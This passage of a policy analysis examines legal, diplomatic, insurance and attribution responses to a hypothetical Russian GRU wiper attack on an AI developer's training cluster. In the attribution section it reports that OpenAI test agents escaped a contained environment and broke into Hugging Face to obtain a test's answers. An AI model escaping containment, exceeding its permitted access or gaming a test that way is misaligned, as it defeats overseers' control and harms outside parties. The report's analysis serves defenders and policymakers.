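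The GRU has been able to rebuild its networks. British and American agencies described Cyclops Blink as a replacement for VPNFilter and said it had been active since at least June 2019, a year after the seizure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* warned in 2022 that victims had to take further steps themselves to keep attackers out. *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* describes a January 2024 operation in which Unit 26165 lost a network of hundreds of routers. Prosecutors date the unit's theft of TP-Link passwords to "at least 2024", so it either replaced the lost network quickly or already had a second one.

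This power would easily cover an attack on an AI developer, because the warrant concerns the hijacked devices and not the final target. It would be most useful if investigators found the network while the GRU was still preparing the attack. Disrupting the network after a wiper had run would not restore any files, but it could delay a second attack. It might reveal other victims too, since the commands sent in 2026 also collected evidence of the GRU's activity.

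### Countermeasures

The measures above are lawful whether or not Russia broke international law, as are expelling diplomats, closing a road border and refusing visas. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. The harm doesn't have to reach any particular threshold before a government can use them, so it could expel Russian officers the morning after an attack on a developer.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but that international law permits in answer to another state's unlawful act. Breaking into servers in Russia to disable them is the obvious example. The rules come mainly from articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001:

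- The other state must have broken an obligation it owed to the state that responds.
- The aim must be to make it stop or repair the harm, not to punish it.
- The response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and should be reversible where possible.
- The responding state should first call on the other to comply and give notice, except in urgent cases.

Confusing the GRU with the FSB would not make a countermeasure unlawful, because Russia is responsible for both. But if a government took a countermeasure against Russia for another country's attack, the countermeasure would be unlawful, even if the government had made the mistake in good faith.

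The obligation Russia would have broken is harder to identify. France, Germany and the Netherlands hold that a cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty, and many lawyers think that destroying equipment on that state's territory would do so. Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule in cyberspace and relies instead on the ban on intervention. That ban covers only coercion in matters a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections or economic policy. Wrecking a private company's training run might be a serious crime without coercing the government. Britain could therefore find it harder than France to justify a countermeasure against the same attack, although its sanctions law is broader.

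A state's legal powers also depend on where the damage occurs. If the GRU destroyed an American company's cluster in Norway, Norway would have the clearest claim. States disagree about whether the United States could then take countermeasures on Norway's behalf. Estonia argued in 2019 that states may help an injured ally in this way, and France rejected the idea the same year. An ally can impose sanctions in either case.

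A wiper also destroys data quickly, so the attack may be over before ministers meet. Retaliating for a completed attack looks like punishment, but ministers could still act to press Russia for compensation or to end a continuing campaign.

American forces also need permission under domestic law. Since 2018 Congress has authorised them to disrupt Russian operations abroad in response to an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks on the American government or people. One act of sabotage against one developer might not amount to a campaign, but several against different companies probably would.

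### Self-defence and Article 5

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter recognises a right to use force in self-defence after an armed attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice described armed attacks as the gravest uses of force, distinguished from lesser ones by their scale and effects. The United States rejects the distinction and claims a right to respond to any unlawful use of force. Any response must also be necessary and proportionate.

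A cyberattack that killed people or destroyed a large building could count as an armed attack. Deleting data almost certainly would not, however expensive the data, unless other states adopted a view like France's that considerable economic damage can be enough. No government treated NotPetya as an armed attack, though it cost billions of dollars. Losing a model that took months to train would be a smaller loss than that, and smaller still if the developer had a copy elsewhere.

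Bombing a data centre is clearly a use of force, however the law treats cyberattacks, and it has already happened in open war. Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes Iranian drone strikes in March 2026 on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, with damage to a third in Bahrain. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of these sites, although most customers had restored their services from copies elsewhere. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. The GRU's known sabotage in NATO countries has mostly been much smaller, and arson by a hired outsider would rarely justify a military response by itself.

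NATO's Article 5 uses the same term, armed attack. If one ally is attacked, each of the others must help it with "such action as it deems necessary", which may include force. Allies have said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger the article, and since 2021 that a series of smaller ones might together amount to an armed attack. They decide case by case and by consensus, and have invoked the article only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The treaty covers allied territory in Europe and North America, so a strike on an American company's data centre in the Gulf would fall outside it.

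Article 4 is the more realistic option. Any ally can call for consultations when it believes its security is under threat, without showing that an armed attack has taken place. Consultation does not penalize Russia directly, but it could produce a joint statement and prepare allies for stronger measures.

The table compares these powers for a GRU attack on an AI developer.

| Power | Trigger | Fit | Likely effect |
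|---|---|---|---|
| US computer-damage charge | Intentional damage to a protected computer | Strong for wipers and altered weights; doubtful for data poisoning | Travel risk for officers; prison for recruits the police can reach |
| US arson charge | Fire or explosives against commercial property | Strong for an attack on American soil | Prison for local recruits |
| US cyber sanctions | Disruption from abroad that threatens the United States | Strong for a leading developer; cannot be used on American insiders | Small for officers, larger for suppliers |
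| US sanctions on Russia | Harm to American or allied security on Russia's behalf | Strong, including for arson | Little extra pressure on the GRU; some on foreign suppliers |
| EU cyber sanctions | Significant attack on a protected system or a third country | Good for cloud providers; uncertain for private clusters | EU-wide travel ban and asset freeze, probably late |
| EU hybrid-threats sanctions | Russian government action that threatens security | Good, including for arson and attacks outside the EU | As above, with power to list ships and buildings |
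| British cyber sanctions | Interference that harms security, prosperity or those affected | Strong | Small for officers, larger for suppliers |
| British sabotage offence | Damage for a foreign power, against British interests | Strong, including for altered weights | Long sentences for recruits in Britain |
| Court-authorised disruption | Probable cause that hijacked American devices served a crime | Strong if the attack used such devices | Immediate loss of tools, which the GRU can rebuild |
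| Retorsion | None | Always available | Depends on how much contact with Russia is left to cut |
| Countermeasures | A breach of international law by Russia | Uncertain, especially if only data is lost | Could disable GRU systems; risk of escalation |
| Self-defence and Article 5 | Armed attack | Weak unless people die or destruction is severe | Strongest as a threat against extreme attacks |

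## A worked example: a destructive attack on a training cluster

In this hypothetical case, an American AI developer is training a model on 20,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used for this work. A wiper deletes the model's checkpoints, the saved states from which engineers can resume training after a fault. The newest surviving copy is thirty days old. The wiper also disrupts a European cloud region, a group of data centres whose other customers include hospitals, shops and a tax office.

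Thirty days on 20,000 accelerators is 14.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, the developer has lost $36 million of computing, or $1.2 million for each day since the surviving copy was made. It has also lost a month to its competitors, which may matter more. The $36 million is modest compared with the losses from earlier attacks such as NotPetya, which cost FedEx about eleven times as much. European ministers would probably care more about the hospitals than about the developer's losses.

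In this example the GRU is responsible, but nobody in the West knows that on the first morning.

### The first days: who did it

The first suspects would include Russia, other states, extortionists and disgruntled employees. Since July 2026 investigators have also had to consider AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves.

That month an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, the company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack. It had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it still did not know who had launched the system or which model powered it.

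Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. Its staff had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep the models off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the two companies' first accounts differed on how the agents got in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

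Hugging Face could reconstruct the intruder's actions from its own records, but another company had the evidence of the intruder's identity. Within hours of losing its checkpoints, a developer should therefore ask other AI companies and cloud providers to search their logs for connections to its network. It should also check its own AI agents, because some may have permission to delete files in the storage that the wiper emptied.

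The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argued in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. An official who blamed a foreign state during those five days would have been wrong, because an American company's software carried out the attack. By contrast, the first public attribution of the Polish energy attack named the right country, though it may have named the wrong Russian service.

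Schneier also asked why OpenAI did not face charges under the American computer-crime statute. He compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that spread beyond its creator's control. A jury convicted Robert Morris, but he had released the worm himself, whereas by OpenAI's account its agents found their own way out of the test. Prosecutors in the hypothetical case would also have to ask what, if anything, a person had intended.

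The wiper would suggest a deliberate attack, because it is built to destroy files, although an extortionist could use one as easily as the GRU. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, were looking for information, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

The attackers' skill would be a poor guide to their identity. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, described campaigns by a hacktivist, criminals and a state spy. Each used AI to do work that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic concluded that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation.

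At the end of the first week, a careful government might only be able to say that the attack was deliberate. Estonia named the GRU within a day of the attack on Threod, but its police had suspects in custody.

### When an AI company names the attacker

If the attackers had used a commercial AI model, the company that runs it might identify them first. It can see things the victim cannot, such as the attackers' instructions to the model, the language they wrote in and their other targets. Anthropic used such evidence to describe a suspected Russian espionage group that had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

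Anthropic identified the hackers cautiously, writing that its attribution was "consistent with public reporting" that linked them to a group called Midnight Blizzard. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), this is Microsoft's name for a group that the US government had connected to the SVR, not the GRU, so the link to a particular service still depended on a government's judgement. Anthropic had been more definite in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), where it called another group of hackers Chinese and state-sponsored.

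A company's attribution is useful evidence, but it cannot replace a government's. Account records show what a user did but not who ordered it, and an AI company has no spies or intercepted calls to find that out. It also cannot expel a diplomat or freeze an officer's assets.

It may also have commercial interests. According to Reuters, Anthropic's 2026 report accused seven Chinese AI developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of misusing Claude, in several cases to train rival models. The accusations may well be true, but a government would want to check them before acting. The government should be even more cautious about an accusation from the victim, because a company that had failed to protect its checkpoints would look better if the attacker were a foreign army.

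### Evidence and trade secrets

Over the following months, investigators would want the wiper, copies of the affected disks, network logs, records of who had access, and proof of what the attack cost. Much of this cooperation is voluntary under American law, although a grand jury can demand documents from a company that refuses.

The developer may have only limited duties to tell the authorities. Under rules adopted in 2023, a company listed on an American exchange must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, $36 million might not be material.

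The European cloud provider would have less choice about reporting. Under the NIS2 directive, it must warn the national authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. It must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about the incident, and a final report within a month of that notification. European officials might know a good deal about the cloud outage before the developer told anyone in Washington about its checkpoints.

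Sharing evidence is risky for the developer, whose logs may contain passwords, the layout of the cluster, the names of unreleased models and the sources of its training data. A surviving checkpoint is even more sensitive, because anyone who copied it would have the unfinished model. The developer can reduce the risk by removing passwords from the logs and letting FBI specialists examine the most sensitive machines on its own premises.

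Hugging Face had a similar problem when it analysed the attack against it. It first tried commercial AI models that run on other companies' computers, but their safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. It then used a model it could run itself, which also kept the intruder's data, and the passwords mentioned in it, inside the company.

Prosecutors can also protect a victim. They did not name the drug maker in the NotPetya indictment, and when the accused never come to court, no defence lawyer demands the victim's documents. A trial of an employee who had helped the GRU would be riskier for the company, although the judge could restrict who saw its trade secrets.

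### The insurance problem

The developer would probably try to claim the $36 million from its insurers. A public attribution could make them less willing to pay, because policies commonly exclude losses caused by war, and some now exclude attacks by states even in peacetime.

The best-known dispute of this kind followed NotPetya. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, wrote in *Merck & Co. v. Ace Am. Ins. Co* (2023) that the malware infected about 10,000 computers at the drug company Merck within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all. Merck claimed on its property insurance, which treated the corruption of data as physical damage. The policies excluded "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents.

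Most of the insurers first expressly raised this exclusion in March 2018, the month after Western governments blamed the Russian military. In August they refused to pay, relying on Kroll, a security consultancy they had hired, which had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely responsible.

The insurers lost because the appeal court held that the exclusion required military action, and that a government's ill will was not enough. The judges did not rule against them out of doubt that Russia was behind the attack. The trial judge had added that the insurers knew about state cyberattacks and could have changed their wording, but had not.

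About $700 million of Merck's $1.4 billion claim was in dispute. The insurers took the case to New Jersey's supreme court but settled in January 2024, just before the hearing, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reported. By then Merck had waited six and a half years. Because of the settlement, the state's highest court never confirmed the appeal court's ruling. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the terms were secret. The lawsuit also made some of Merck's internal findings public, because the judges quoted at length from its investigation of the attack.

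Insurers have since rewritten many policies. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required its members to exclude some state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. According to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), the exclusion must at least cover attacks that significantly impair a state's security or its ability to function. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) adds that the policy must set out how the insurer and the policyholder will decide whether a state was responsible.

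Lloyd's sorted these exclusions into numbered types in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024). The table applies the four still in general use to the hypothetical attack, assuming the evidence points to the GRU.

| Type | What the insurer does not pay for | Likely result for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any state-backed cyberattack | No payment |
| 2 | State-backed attacks in a war; outside war, all losses from an attack that significantly impairs a state | Payment, unless the cloud outage cripples a European state or the insurer can tie the attack to a war |
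| 3 | State-backed attacks in a war; outside war, losses inside the state that the attack significantly impairs | Payment for the American cluster even if the outage cripples a European state, unless the insurer can tie the attack to a war |
| 5 | State-backed attacks in a war; outside war, losses from an attack that damages infrastructure broadly and leads a state to respond with force | Payment, unless the insurer can tie the attack to a war |

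An official statement naming Russia would harm the developer most under Type 1, because it would give the insurer much of the proof it needed. If governments said nothing, the insurer could still hire its own investigators, as Merck's insurers did. But the insurer usually has to prove that a state was responsible, which is harder without a government's help.

Under the other three types, the insurer's best argument might be that the attack was part of Russia's war against Ukraine. Data centres on both sides became targets in October 2026. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) reports that Ukraine struck Yandex, then hit sites used by the social network VKontakte and by Sberbank, a bank that also develops AI models. If the American developer also supplied the Ukrainian army, the insurer could describe the wiper as an attack on Ukraine's war effort. The developer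 would reply that the United States was not fighting Russia.

Nobody can be sure whether the insurer or the victim would win. The Lloyd's Market Association does not promise that any of the approved clauses it publishes will work as an exclusion. Simmons & Simmons describe the new wordings as largely untested and think an English court might have decided Merck's case differently. They also expect a conflict over timing, because the victim needs money at once and the insurer wants to wait for the investigation. The insurer could compromise by paying the immediate costs of responding while keeping its right to refuse the rest.

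Even if no war exclusion applied, the insurer might not pay the full $36 million. It could accept that it owed the cost of recreating the data but dispute the hourly price of the chips, especially if the developer owned them.

### Suing Russia

The developer would have little chance of recovering the money from Russia. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states from most lawsuits in American courts, and its exceptions don't fit hacking well. One covers wrongful damage to property in the United States, but courts have generally required the whole wrongful act to take place there, and GRU hackers usually work from Russia.

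The Democratic National Committee sued Russia after the GRU stole its emails, but in 2019 a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim because of this immunity. The Act also has an exception for state-sponsored terrorism, but it covers death and personal injury, not lost data, and applies only to countries that the United States has designated as sponsors of terrorism.

A physical attack might be different. After agents of Chile's government killed the exiled politician Orlando Letelier with a car bomb in Washington in 1976, an American court allowed his family to sue Chile. If a GRU recruit burned down a data centre in Texas, its owner could argue that it should likewise be allowed to sue Russia. To collect damages, the owner would then need to find Russian state property that American law allowed it to seize, and most Russian state property has its own immunity.

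Civil courts are more useful for taking away the hackers' tools. Since 2016 Microsoft has used lawsuits against Unit 26165's hackers to take control of web addresses they used for phishing. The developer or its cloud provider could try the same if it found addresses the hackers were still using.

### What would happen, and when

The timetable assumes that governments act about as quickly as they did after NotPetya and the attacks on Georgia and Poland, when they took four to eight months to name a culprit.

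| Time after the attack | Likely response | For the developer | For the public | For future targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | The FBI and the victims preserve evidence; other AI companies check their logs | A stronger insurance claim and criminal case | Less risk of a false accusation | Private warnings |
| Weeks 2 to 6 | Cyber agencies publish technical details of the wiper | Help in finding any access the attackers still have | Advice for hospitals and other cloud customers | A chance to block the same tools |
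| Months 1 to 6 | The FBI disrupts hijacked routers, if the attackers used them | Less risk of a second attack | Safer home and office routers | Delay while the GRU rebuilds |
| Months 4 to 8 | Allies blame Russia, and perhaps the GRU | Official support for its account; possible trouble with insurers | An explanation of the outage | A clearer idea of who might attack them |
| Months 6 to 15 | The United States and Britain sanction officers and suppliers | No compensation | A visible penalty | Suppliers more wary of GRU customers |
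| Years 1 to 5 | American prosecutors charge officers; the EU lists them | A detailed public account, but probably no trial | Evidence that people can examine | Officers less able to travel for close-access work |
| Years 1 to 7 | The developer and its insurers settle | Its most likely source of money | Little | A better idea of what policies cover |

An arrest could change this order. If the GRU had paid an employee or a local recruit to help, police might hold a suspect within days. Prosecutors could then bring charges before any government had publicly blamed Russia.

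Governments could do more for the developer in the first six weeks than in the following five years, because they could still help it remove the attackers and prevent a second attack. They should also warn the developer before publicly naming Russia, so that it can prepare for its insurers' questions. They should not delay the announcement to protect one company's insurance claim, since other AI developers need to know who is attacking them.

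The developer could have prevented most of the loss itself by keeping backups in storage that an intruder in its main network could not reach. If it had saved one checkpoint a week there, the wiper could have destroyed at most seven days of work, worth $8.4 million. According to Fortune, Ukraine limited the damage from Russian attacks during the October strikes by keeping critical data on servers in allied countries. A developer's backups would not need to be abroad.
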